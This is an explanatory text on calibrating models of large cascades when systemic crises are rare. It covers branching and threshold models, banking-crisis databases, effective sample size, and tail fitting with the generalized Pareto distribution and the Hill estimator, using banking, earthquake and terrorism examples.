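# Calibrating models of large cascades when systemic crises are rare

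## What a cascade model contains and what calibrating its tail means

A cascade is a chain of failures in which some failures cause others. When a transmission line in a power grid trips, its current moves to neighbouring lines, some of which may overload and trip. The August 2003 blackout cascaded across the north-east of North America and affected 50 million people (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010, *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure*). Banks can fail in chains when one bank's default leaves its lenders short of funds. Failures can also cascade through an agent ecosystem, a population of AI agents that act on their own and affect one another through messages, markets or shared software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures that spread when one agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid input.

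The size of a cascade is the total number of failures, including the first, or the total loss. A systemic crisis is a cascade large enough to impair the whole system, not just some of its members.

A cold spreading through a school is an everyday example of a cascade. If one child arrives ill and infects two classmates, one of whom infects a teacher, the cascade has size four. Most colds stop at about that size, but occasionally so many teachers are absent that the school has to close, which is a systemic crisis for the school. If a bad lunch instead makes forty people ill on the same afternoon, the attendance register looks much the same, but the illness has not passed from person to person. This is a common shock, meaning one cause that affects many members at once, and keeping children apart would not prevent it.

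A cascade model is a set of rules for how failures start and spread, precise enough to calculate how often cascades of each size will happen. Calibration means choosing the model's parameter values so that it agrees with evidence. Calibrating the tail means accurately setting the parameters that determine how often very large cascades happen and how large they get.

### Tails and return periods

The tail is the part of a distribution that holds the rare, very large events. In many systems it follows a power law. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, writes this as P(X > x) = L(x)·x^(−α), where X is the loss, x is a given level, and L is a function that hardly changes once x is large. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means larger extremes. The power law usually holds only for large losses, so fitting it also requires choosing a cut-off, u, above which losses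 count as part of the tail.

The return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. If a loss of some size or worse has a 5% chance of happening in any year, its return period is 20 years. A "hundred-year" event can come much sooner than its name suggests, with about a 26% chance of occurring within the next thirty years. The table starts from a loss with a return period of 20 years and shows how the tail index alone determines the distribution of larger losses.

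| Tail index α | Chance of exceeding twice a given loss, relative to exceeding the loss itself | Return period of a loss ten times the 20-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 20,000 years |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2,000 years |
| 1 | 1/2 | 200 years |
| 0.5 | about 0.7 | 63 years |

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. A real system's losses are always finite, because it has a limited number of members and a limited amount to lose. In practice, the average of past losses does not settle down as more losses are recorded, because each new largest loss pulls it up. Taleb also notes that, for any power-law tail, when the total of many losses is very large, the largest single loss accounts for nearly all of it.

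### Branching processes

The simplest cascade model is the branching process, which epidemiologists use for outbreaks and Dobson and colleagues apply to power line failures. Failures come in stages. Each failure in one stage independently produces a random number of failures in the next, and the average number is the branching ratio, R.

A single failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the mean cascade size is therefore 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). This gives a mean of 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99, so a small error in R near 1 causes a large error in the estimated mean.

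The mean leaves out most of the variation in cascade size. Suppose that every cascade starts from one failure, that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events), and that the system is too large to run out of members. The exact distribution of cascade sizes then gives the following.

| R | Mean size | Chance that a cascade reaches 100 failures | Share of all failures that belong to such cascades |
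|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 2 in 100 billion | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 93% |

At R = 0.9, more than 98% of cascades stay below a hundred failures, but the rest account for a third of all the damage. A sample of a few dozen cascades could easily include none of these large ones.

At R = 1, the probability of a cascade of size s falls as s^(−1.5), so the probability of exceeding s falls as s^(−0.5), which is a tail index of 0.5. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, which agrees with the formula for mean cascade size, since 1/(1 − R) grows without limit as R approaches 1. Just below R = 1, the power law holds only up to a cutoff size, beyond which probabilities drop exponentially. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) includes a formula for how this cutoff grows as R nears 1. In the Poisson case, the cutoff is roughly 190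 failures at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99.

Above R = 1, some cascades never die out on their own and stop only when they run out of members or something else intervenes. In Dobson and colleagues' example of a system with 1,000 components, the chance that all of them fail is 2.5% at R = 1 and about 80% at R = 2. The process only generates numbers of failures per stage that can match those of real cascades, and Dobson and colleagues do not claim that each line failure physically causes the particular failures that follow it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about the underlying mechanism.

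### Threshold models

A branching process treats every transmission as an independent random event, but transmissions often depend on one another. For example, a bank may absorb one borrower's default but fail after the third. In the sociologist Duncan Watts's threshold model, from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), each member of a network fails once at least a set fraction of its neighbours have failed. Watts wrote as much about fads and new technologies as about breakdowns, but researchers have since used the model for default contagion in financial networks, according to *Trend-driven information cascades on random networks* (2015).

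With a threshold of one quarter, a member with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, while a member with ten fails only after three have. Early in a cascade, hardly any member has more than one failed neighbour, so the cascade can grow only through members that fail after a single neighbour does. Watts calls these members vulnerable.

The threshold model also has a branching ratio, R, at least for the first few steps. Watts's condition for large cascades is in effect that each failure reaches, on average, more than one new vulnerable member. If every member has four neighbours and a threshold of one quarter, each failure spreads to the three neighbours that have not yet failed, so R starts at 3 and the whole network can fail. If every member has five neighbours and the same threshold, one failed neighbour is no longer enough to make a member fail, so R starts at 0 and a single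 failure does not spread.

Outcomes are less clear-cut in real networks, which mix well-connected and poorly connected members. Watts simulated random networks of 10,000 members, starting each run from one failure, and found that large cascades occur only within a certain range of connectivity. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, describes the same range, bounded by two transitions. Near the lower end, where links are few, cascade sizes follow a power law. Near the upper end, most cascades stop almost at once and a few spread across the network, with little in between. Watts judged this second pattern harder to anticipate. It also makes calibration difficult, because there is no slope to extrapolate from small cascades to large ones. He described systems as "robust yet fragile" when they withstand shocks for a long time and then collapse under one that looked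 no different beforehand.

A variant closer to engineering gives each member a load and a capacity. In *How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012), a failed member passes its load in equal parts to its neighbours. Suppose every member has a capacity of 100. One fails while carrying 100, and the others each carry 80. Each of the failed member's four neighbours receives 25, reaches 105 and fails. If the neighbours had been carrying 70, they would have reached 95 and the cascade would have ended with one failure.

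### The three kinds of parameter

Both models leave three things to calibrate. The first is the start rate, which covers how often an initial failure occurs and how often a common shock produces many at once. The second is transmission, which means R in a branching process and the thresholds, links and safety margins in a threshold model. The third is the loss tail, where a cut-off and a tail index describe how losses are distributed when cascades are large. The number of failures does not determine the loss tail, because members differ in size and the failure of one large bank can cause greater losses than the failures of a hundred small ones.

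The three do not matter equally. Suppose a system has 50 initial failures a year, and each spreads as a Poisson branching process with R = 0.9. A cascade of 100 or more failures then has a return period of about fourteen months. Halving the rate of initial failures doubles that to a little over two years, while lowering R to 0.8 at the original rate lengthens it to about fourteen years.

Tessone and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their load model. Changing the size of the initial shock by 10 to 50% altered the final damage only slightly, while the network's shape, the safety margin and the spread of thresholds mattered much more. Their network is stylised, with the same number of neighbours for every member, so the result does not prove that shocks are secondary in banking or elsewhere. It is still a reason to estimate the start rate and transmission separately, because frequent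 shocks that spread poorly can produce as many large cascades as rare shocks that spread well, and the two cases need different remedies.

### What a calibrated model is for

Bank regulators want such numbers to set capital buffers, the funds that let a bank absorb losses without failing. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2005) separates expected losses, which a bank should cover through its pricing and provisions, from rare peak losses, which capital is meant to absorb. The committee set capital at a level that losses should exceed with a probability of 0.1% a year, a return period of a thousand years. It chose such a strict level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

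The nominal return period can be far from the real one. *99.9% – really?*, a Bank of Finland paper, puts the actual safety of an average-quality loan portfolio under those rules at 95 to 99%, or a failure as often as once in twenty years. The gap arose mainly because only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be able to absorb losses. Still, the example shows that a drop in confidence from 99.9% to between 95 and 99% means a failure rate ten to fifty times higher.

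Regulators also write rules that depend on how much harm one failure does to everyone else. *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (Federal Reserve, 2015), on global systemically important banks (GSIBs), starts from expected loss, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the damage its failure would do. A bank whose failure would do twice the damage of a reference bank's must be half as likely to fail, so it must hold more capital. To find out how much more, the Federal Reserve fitted a curve to the worst 5% of annual returns at the 50 largest American bank holding companies between 1987 and 2014. On that curve, the chance of a loss halves each time its size grows by 1.5% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily).

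That is an exponential tail. If losses instead followed a power law with a tail index of 2, halving the chance of an 8% loss would take 3.3 percentage points of extra capital rather than 1.5. The Federal Reserve showed that its estimates become more uncertain towards the extremes, where there are few events. In March 2026 it proposed changing some of the coefficients that set the surcharges.

An insurer that misjudges the tail index can charge far too little. Suppose it promises to pay the full amount of any loss that exceeds 1 billion dollars, and such a loss has a 5% chance of occurring each year. With a tail index of 2, the average payout is 2 billion, and the insurer must collect 100 million a year to break even. With an index of 1.5 it needs 150 million, and with 1.1 it needs 550 million. With an index of 1, no premium is enough. The chance of a claim is the same in every case, so the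 insurer can't use years without a claim to tell these cases apart.

If an insurer underestimates everyday claims by a tenth, it loses about a tenth on that business, finds out within a year or two and raises its prices. But an error in the tail can stay hidden for decades and then cause large losses all at once. Dobson and colleagues argue that the tail also matters for blackouts, with risk defined as probability times cost. If the tail were exponential, large blackouts would carry negligible risk and planners could ignore them. With a power law, the total risk of large blackouts can equal or exceed that of small ones.

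The analyst therefore starts with the crisis record, because its effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information) limits everything that follows. The next steps are to fit the tail to past losses and then the mechanism to small failures, to check one estimate against the other. An out-of-sample test, on events not used in the fitting, then shows how far to trust the result. Where the result is not reliable, the analyst uses bounds, which are limits that a quantity cannot exceed under stated assumptions, and scenarios, which are specified sequences of events with no probability attached.

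## Assembling the crisis record and counting what it is worth

Laeven and Valencia, economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, first published the broadest record of banking crises in 2008 and have updated it since. Their *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (2026) lists 164 crises, including borderline cases, that began between 1970 and 2025 in countries at every income level. For each crisis, it gives the starting year and, where data exist, the cost to the government, the emergency lending to banks and the lost output.

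An episode enters the list when two conditions hold. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, heavy losses or bank closures, and the authorities must respond with significant intervention, which means at least three of these six measures:

- a deposit freeze or a bank holiday (a temporary closure of banks)
- nationalisation of important banks
- restructuring of banks at a public cost of at least 3% of GDP
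- emergency lending to banks of at least 5% of their deposits and foreign liabilities, and more than double the level before the crisis
- guarantees of bank debts that go beyond a higher limit on deposit insurance
- purchases of bank assets worth at least 5% of GDP

Severe distress counts as a crisis even without the second condition. Distress is severe if bad loans exceed 20% of all loans and have at least doubled in three years, if banks holding at least 20% of the system's assets close, or if restructuring costs the state more than 5% of GDP. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds rest on judgement.

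The 2026 edition adds 13 episodes. To find them, the two economists searched IMF reports from 2017 to 2025 for about 250 words that signal banking trouble, then checked the candidates by hand. Ten met the definition, and Nicaragua (2018), Vietnam (2022) and Sri Lanka (2023) were included as borderline cases. Most of the new crises began outside the financial sector, several of them with the fall in oil prices from late 2014, which hit Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad. Because these crises are partly common shocks, treating every bank failure in them as the result of an earlier one would overestimate the branching ratio.

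### Rival lists

Other economists' lists differ from this one. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff worked from historical accounts, as did Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor. Christina Romer and David Romer graded financial distress from reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Identifying Banking Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2018) compares the lists for Germany and proposes a revised list.

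| List | German banking crises since 1970 |
|---|---|
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 1977, 2008 |
| Schularick and Taylor | 2008 |
| Romer and Romer | 1974, 2003, 2007 |
| Laeven and Valencia | 2008 |
| Baron and colleagues | 2003, 2008, 2011 |

Over half a century, one crisis implies a return period of about 50 years and three imply about 17.

In their revision, Baron and colleagues added a crisis if bank shares had fallen by more than 30% and there was strong evidence of panics or widespread bank failures. They removed one if shares had fallen by less and the accounts described neither, so 1974 and 1977 dropped out for Germany. These changes affect the severity of recorded crises as well as their frequency, because GDP fell from peak to trough by an average of 6.6% in the crises they added and 2.4% in those they removed. They also counted the euro-area troubles of 2010 to 2012 as new crises in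 a dozen countries where Laeven and Valencia record a single crisis beginning in 2008.

Sources that agree a crisis happened can still date it differently. In *Banking Crises without Panics* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2020), the 30% fall in bank shares comes on average about three months before Reinhart and Rogoff's crisis date and more than seven months before any panic. The paper dates severe distress in Japan from 1990, while Laeven and Valencia start the crisis in 1997. An analyst studying what Japanese banks owed one another just before the crisis would therefore look at 1989 or 1996, depending on the source. Laeven and Valencia also date Ghana's latest crisis inconsistently, to 2015 in their list of additions and to 2017 in their full table.

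The ECB's database, described in *A new database for financial crises in European countries* (Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues, 2017), is meant for calibrating models. It combines an index of financial stress with the judgement of national and European authorities, who may not be impartial about whether a crisis happened under their supervision. The number of crises also varies between databases. Macro Hive's *Literature agrees financial crises are predictable* gives 151 crises since 1970 for the previous Laeven–Valencia edition, 120 for Reinhart and Rogoff, and 62 for a list by Michael Bordo and co-authors that starts in 1973, although the lists cover different countries and end in different years.

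Crisis chronologies disagree most about small crises. *Regional Financial Crises* (Hoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 25 chronologies for the United States and finds only seven crises that at least half of them include. Yet at least one chronology marks a crisis in about a third of all years. Within those years, the paper identifies 1,565 state-level episodes since 1870 in which at least one bank failed and deposits or wholesale funding shrank. State output was about 4% lower a year after such an episode, compared with a fall of about 14% at the worst point after a nationwide crisis. National lists omit most of these mid-sized events, which an analyst needs to estimate how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

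### Crises that arrive in waves

The 164 crises in Laeven and Valencia's table began in only 37 of the 56 years it covers. Twenty-two began in 2008, and 74 began between 1990 and 1998, a period that included the aftermath of the Soviet break-up, Mexico's "Tequila" crisis and the Asian crisis. Laeven and Valencia attribute such waves to shared global or regional shocks, contagion between similar countries and cross-border lending.

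Crises with a shared cause repeat some of the same information, and the effective sample size measures how much. Take n observations, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of m independent observations would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

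m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of observations, m, falls from n when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a sample of any size is worth at most ten independent observations.

The 22 crises of 2008 count as about seven independent ones if ρ is 0.1, four if it is 0.2 and two if it is 0.5. Applying one correlation to the whole table would discount the record too much, since Chile's 1976 crisis had little to do with Iceland's in 2008. A milder calculation assumes correlation only between crises that began in the same year. The average crisis in the table shares its starting year with 7.7 others, so 7.7 replaces n − 1.

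| Correlation within a starting year | Independent crises that the 164 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 164 |
| 0.2 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 19 |

These figures are still generous, because the calculation treats the American and British crises of 2007 as unrelated to those of 2008.

The table does not show ρ for losses directly, but the yearly counts allow a rough estimate of it for frequency. An average of 2.9 crises began each year. If they were independent, the variance of the yearly count would also be about 2.9, but it is about 17, nearly six times as large. The 164 crises therefore give about as precise an estimate of the average frequency as 28 independent ones would. With 160 countries, a correlation of just 0.03 between any two in the same year is enough to produce the extra variance. Part of that variance comes instead from the rise in the number of countries in the early 1990s. However,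 the calculation ignores dependence between neighbouring years, which would lower the effective number of crises.

The same caution applies to the 1,565 American episodes, which all fall within roughly 50 years, with about 30 states in distress at a time. If states moved in lockstep, there would be only about 50 independent observations. Hoon and colleagues allow for this by clustering their standard errors by state and year. When they also removed effects common to all states in a given year, the estimated losses shrank, but output was still about 2.4% lower after five years.

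Correlation between crises also weakens tests that hold out some of them, because Austria's 2008 crisis is hardly an independent check on a model fitted to Germany's. Correlation alone does not show whether a wave of crises came from a common shock or from contagion. To distinguish the two, an analyst needs the causes and the order of events, which *Historical Banking Crises* (Baron and Dieckelmann, 2019) compiles alongside bank failures, panics and policy responses.

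### Crises that someone stopped

In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 42 billion dollars in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Signature Bank then lost about a fifth of its deposits, and a third regional bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May. The three held 2% of American deposits. Credit Suisse, which held 14.2% of the Swiss banking system's assets, also failed in March.

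The 2023 banking turmoil in the United States and Switzerland is not in Laeven and Valencia's list of 164 systemic crises. The American authorities protected all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of bank liabilities, the guarantees covered particular banks and not the whole system, and restructuring cost the state nothing. The Swiss central bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, around a fifth of the country's GDP, before UBS took the bank over. That came to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just under the definition's 5% threshold. Laeven and Valencia apply their definition correctly, and they judge that early intervention kept the American runs from becoming systemic. A tail calibrated to their list therefore omits episodes that could have become systemic crises without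 a rescue.

Baron and colleagues found many more cases of this kind. Many of the crashes in bank shares without a panic were well-documented episodes of heavy bank losses in which lenient regulators, implicit guarantees or outright intervention had kept creditors from running. Even without a panic, GDP was 2.9% lower three years after a 30% fall in bank shares. The record may also be missing a whole wave of crises from the pandemic, since Laeven and Valencia credit policy support and stronger banks with preventing one.

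If a banking system comes close to a crisis every 20 years on average, and the authorities stop half of these episodes early, the record will contain one crisis every 40 years on average. A branching ratio fitted to that record includes the effect of the authorities' interventions. It is right for forecasting if the authorities remain as quick and as willing to intervene as before, but too low for estimating what would happen without intervention.

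Rescues can also add entries. An episode with significant distress is included if the authorities took three large measures, so a late, expensive rescue can count when an early, cheap one would not. Whether a system appears in the record therefore depends partly on how well its authorities performed.

One partial remedy is to record a rescued episode as a cascade of at least the size it had reached. The analyst then fits the model using the probability of reaching that size, not the probability of stopping exactly there. Statisticians call this censoring, and the standard method assumes that the decision to intervene was unrelated to how far the cascade would have gone. But central banks step in where they expect the worst, so even the corrected estimate is likely to make large cascades look rarer than they would be without rescues.

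### Losses against an assumed trend

The median crisis cost 31.75% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 10.8% in the rest. To calculate a loss, Laeven and Valencia fit a trend to GDP over the 20 years before the crisis, or as many as are available, and extend it over the starting year and the next three. They add up the gaps between that trend and actual GDP and divide by one year's trend GDP. A loss of about 32% means output averaged roughly 8% below trend over the four years.

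The choice of trend matters most after a boom. If a country's GDP was 100 before the crisis and stays at 100 for four years, a 3% growth trend gives gaps of 3, 6.1, 9.3 and 12.6, a loss of about 30% of a year's GDP. If a credit boom had raised growth to 5% and the trend follows it, the loss is about 50% for the same actual output. Laeven and Valencia report that the ranking of crises is robust to fitting the trend over other periods, and they present the measure mainly as a guide to relative size. But a tail index depends on the ratios between large losses, so a stable ranking is not enough to estimate it.

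The window is fixed at four years, whether or not the crisis has ended. Greece's loss of 64.9% covers 2008 to 2011, but the bank holiday and deposit freeze came in summer 2015. For crises that began between 2017 and 2019, the window includes the pandemic year of 2020.

Laeven and Valencia warn that these losses occurred around crises and may also have had other causes. This matters most for the ten crises with losses above 100% of GDP. They include Burundi's in 1994, during a civil war, and oil-exporting Equatorial Guinea's in 2015, after the price of oil had collapsed. Banks were probably not the main reason that either country lost so much output. Another 42 crises have a loss of exactly zero and 18 have no figure, which leaves just over 100 positive losses for studying the size of losses.

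### The frequency of crises in one country

Danielsson's December 2024 column, *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, uses a figure from the 2018 edition of the database: a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis once every 43 years. How much could an analyst learn about the true rate from a single country's history, with one crisis in 43 years?

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number of crises in 43 years, the probability of none is e^(−λ) and the probability of exactly one is λe^(−λ). An exact 95% interval contains every λ that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower.

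- **Lowest plausible rate.** The chance of at least one crisis is 1 − e^(−λ). It equals 2.5% when λ = 0.0253, and 43 / 0.0253 is about 1,700 years per crisis.
- **Highest plausible rate.** The chance of at most one crisis is e^(−λ)(1 + λ). It equals 2.5% when λ = 5.57, and 43 / 5.57 is about 8 years per crisis.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a crisis every 8 years to one every 1,700 years. For a regulator who wants banks to withstand a crisis of a given severity, the yearly probability could be anywhere from 13% to 0.06%. The German lists imply return periods of 17 and 50 years, both well inside this range, so for a single country the shortage of data matters more than the dispute over definitions.

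The interval also assumes that the rate was constant for 43 years. Danielsson argues that the rate changes, because after a crisis nobody overlooks the same risk again, and new constraints change how prices move. On that view, even a much longer national record would mix several systems, and the years before the last big reform would not describe the present one.

### What pooling buys

Pooling treats the histories of several countries as one long history. Thirty countries observed for 43 years provide 1,290 country-years, and at the average rate they would have 30 crises. If the countries are independent, the same calculation then gives a far narrower interval.

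| Evidence | Crises | Country-years | 95% interval for the return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 1 | 43 | 8 to 1,700 years |
| Thirty independent countries | 30 | 1,290 | 30 to 64 years |
| Thirty countries with a correlation of 0.17 | worth 5 | worth 215 | 18 to 130 years |

The correlation in the last row is only an illustration. At that correlation, thirty countries provide as much information as five independent ones, and adding thirty more would raise that number only to about five and a half. If the countries are independent, the interval is narrow enough that the choice of crisis list is the larger source of error, since lists can differ by a factor of three.

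Pooling also requires the countries to have similar crisis rates. Suppose that half have a crisis every 20 years and half every 200. The pooled estimate is one every 36 years, which is wrong for every country, and more data would make it more precise without correcting it.

Repeat crises give a rough check on whether a few countries are far more prone to crises than the rest. Laeven and Valencia found more than two crises in only five countries, with four in Argentina and three each in Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nicaragua and Ukraine. If 170 countries all had the same rate, chance would put about a dozen in that group. The record therefore shows no sign of such a difference, although the test is weak, because some countries are young and a crisis can take years to end before another can begin.

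Partial pooling relaxes the assumption. An analyst might treat the group's experience as equivalent to two crises in 86 years and add each country's own 43 years to it. A country with no crises then gets an estimate of one every 65 years instead of never, and a country with three gets one every 26 years instead of every 14. The weight on the group depends on how similar the analyst thinks the countries are, and there are too few crises per country to estimate that similarity well.

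The assumption that countries are similar is harder to defend for the size of losses than for their frequency. The median loss in high-income countries is about three times that in other countries, while bad loans peak at a median of 11% of all loans in high-income countries and 30% in the others. Many of the high-income crises were also part of the 2008 wave. A tail index fitted to all the losses would mix the two groups and might be wrong for both, while one fitted only to high-income countries would depend largely on that wave.

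## Fitting the tail directly from the sizes of past events

The most direct way to calibrate the tail is to use only the sizes of past crises, without modelling how they spread. An analyst fits a curve to the largest recorded losses and extends it to losses larger than any yet seen. Hydrologists, seismologists and insurers have long worked this way.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

The average of many independent observations tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution behind them. A similar theorem covers the largest observations. Pisarenko and Sornette, in *Characterization of the Frequency of Extreme Events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, use it to study earthquakes. Take a cut-off u, keep only the losses above it, and let y be the amount by which a loss exceeds u. As u rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches the generalized Pareto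 distribution, for a very wide class of starting distributions:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess and changes with the cut-off u. The shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rarer, and in theory it is the same for every sufficiently high cut-off. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. In the table, the cut-off and the scale are both 10 billion dollars.

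| Shape ξ | Type of tail | Chance that a loss above 10 billion exceeds 30 billion | Chance that it exceeds 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | ends at 30 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | exponential | 14% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | power law, α = 2 | 25% | 1 in 36 |

The theorem lets an analyst fit a tail without knowing the mechanism behind it. But it describes a limit and does not specify how high the threshold u must be for the approximation to hold. It also assumes independent draws from one distribution, and crises that come in waves do not meet that assumption.

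The method can do well where data are plentiful. In January 2015 the Swiss franc rose 15.5% against the euro in a day. Daníelsson (2016), in *Financial Policy in Highly Volatile Economies*, compared how often such a jump should occur under five standard risk models. It would never occur under two of them, and would occur about once in 10^217 years under a third, once in 14 million years under a fourth, and once in 109 years under the extreme-value model. The same slides show that precision falls quickly with less data, even if the analyst knows the true distribution. With 10,000 observations, a 99% interval for the risk runs from about 0.9 to 1.13 times the true value, and with 1,000 it runs from 0.7 to 1.6. With 500, Daníelsson compares the forecast to a random number.

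### From ten losses to a fifty-year loss

Fitting a tail takes three steps: choose u, estimate α and extrapolate. The simplest version sets σ = ξu, which reduces the generalized Pareto distribution to a pure power law above the cut-off:

P(X > x, given X > u) = (x/u)^(−α)

Under this law, the logarithm of x/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. An analyst can therefore average the logarithms and invert the result. This is the Hill estimator:

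α = k / S, where S = ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)

Here k is the number of losses above the cut-off. The same value maximises the likelihood of the data, which is proportional to α^k·e^(−αS).

Suppose a financial system has had ten losses above 10 billion dollars in 50 years: 10.5, 11, 12, 13.5, 15, 17.5, 21, 27, 38 and 75 billion. The natural logarithms of these losses, each divided by 10 billion, add up to 6.68, so the estimated tail exponent α is 10/6.68, or 1.5. Losses above 10 billion happen once in five years on average, and a loss above x billion has a return period of 5·(x/10)^1.5 years. The 50-year loss is therefore 46 billion, and the 500-year loss is 215 billion, almost three times the largest on record.

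The standard error of the Hill estimator is α/√k, which is 0.47 here, so the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. The 50-year loss is ten times rarer than a loss at the cut-off and 10^(1/α) times larger. Across the interval, that makes it 2.6 to 57 times larger, or 26 billion to 570 billion. The average of all losses above the cut-off is uα/(α − 1), which is 30 billion at the central estimate and 17 billion at the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, the average does not exist because α is below 1.

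A symmetric interval is crude for ten events. The sum of the logarithms follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.72 to 2.56 for α and 2.5 to 25 for the multiple. The upper limit of the multiple is lower than before, but its range still spans a factor of ten, and the interval for α still includes values below 1, for which the mean is infinite.

Even the exact interval assumes a pure power law above 10 billion. Pisarenko and Sornette quote a formula that gives the shape a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√k when the analyst also estimates the scale. With ξ at 0.67 and ten events, the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.37 to 1.70. Ten events are too few to tell whether losses have a hard limit, an exponential tail or a power-law tail with no mean.

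The estimate also depends heavily on single events. Without the largest loss, of 75 billion, α would be 1.9. Adding an eleventh loss of 300 billion to the original ten would lower α to 1.1. Errors in measuring a loss matter less, because the estimator uses logarithms. If the largest loss had been 150 billion instead of 75 billion, α would be 1.36.

Percentiles are also unreliable when there are few events. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*, a post by Brinley Codd and Gimber on a blog by Bank of England staff, gives an example from terrorism. The United States had 109 fatal attacks in the 31 years to August 2001, and the 95th percentile was 3 deaths. Adding September 2001, which included the attacks of 11 September, raised it to 13. A few extra events can shift a percentile by only a few places in the ranking, so the jump reflects the wide gaps between the death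 tolls of the largest attacks. Even 13 was a tiny fraction of the number who died on 11 September.

Estimating α to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 380 tail events, because the relative margin of error is 1.96/√k for k independent events. Laeven and Valencia's table has just over 100 positive losses, which would give a margin of about 20% if all were independent tail events. New crises have begun at a rate of 2.9 a year, so recording 380 would take about 130 years, or 1,300 years if only the largest tenth counted as tail events. Dependence between crises makes both times longer.

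### Where the tail begins

Lowering the cut-off adds events to a small sample, but it can worsen the fit, as Pisarenko and Sornette found with earthquakes. They took shallow earthquakes from a global catalogue for 1977 to 2000 and measured each by its seismic moment, which reflects the energy released. A low cut-off gave a poor fit, so they raised it to a moment equivalent to a magnitude of about 5.3. That left 4,985 earthquakes in subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another.

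The fitted shape was 1.51 with a standard error of 0.036, giving a tail index of about 0.66, apparently accurate to within a few per cent. At that index, the average energy of an earthquake would be infinite. Pisarenko and Sornette point out that the Earth is finite, so the curve must bend down somewhere. To find where, they generated thousands of artificial catalogues from the fitted distribution and compared them with the largest real earthquakes. The 17 largest, of magnitude 7.8 and above, fell clearly below the curve. One possible reason is that such ruptures already break through the full thickness of the layer in which earthquakes start, so they can only grow in length and width.

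Refitting a power law to those 17 earthquakes alone gave a very different answer.

| Earthquakes used | Shape ξ | Standard error | Tail index α |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,985 | 1.51 | 0.036 | 0.66 |
| The 17 largest | 0.64 | 0.156 | 1.56 |

The larger sample gives an estimate with a standard error less than a quarter as large, but that estimate differs from the one that fits the largest earthquakes by more than five times the larger standard error. The thousands of moderate earthquakes determined the result, and their sizes follow a different curve. Using only the 17 largest avoids this bias but is less precise. Across the 90% interval for ξ, the chance of exceeding the largest earthquake in the catalogue varies by a factor of 14. Pisarenko and Sornette also fitted three different families of curve to the end of the tail, but there was too little data to choose between them. They thought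 statistical methods had reached their limit, and that further progress would need either several more decades of earthquake data or an understanding of the physics.

Similarly, adding the 1,565 American state-level banking crises that Hoon and colleagues identified to a few dozen nationwide ones would greatly shrink the standard error. The smaller error would be justified only if the same process produces both kinds of crisis, and the tail fit alone cannot establish that.

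### The probability of a 9/11-sized attack

The record of terrorist attacks is much longer than that of systemic crises, and it includes one attack far larger than the rest. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack on the scale of 9/11 had been, given the sizes of the others. Their database lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. After they removed the 9/11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data, the largest remaining attack was a bombing with about 500 deaths.

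They then drew a new sample of the same size at random from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap). They fitted a tail to this sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread shows its uncertainty. The main cut-off was 10 deaths, which an automatic method chose by minimising the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. The fitted exponent of 2.4 describes the probability of one exact size. The probability of exceeding a size falls one power more slowly, so the tail index is 1.4.

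| Tail model | Cut-off | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law | chosen anew for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |
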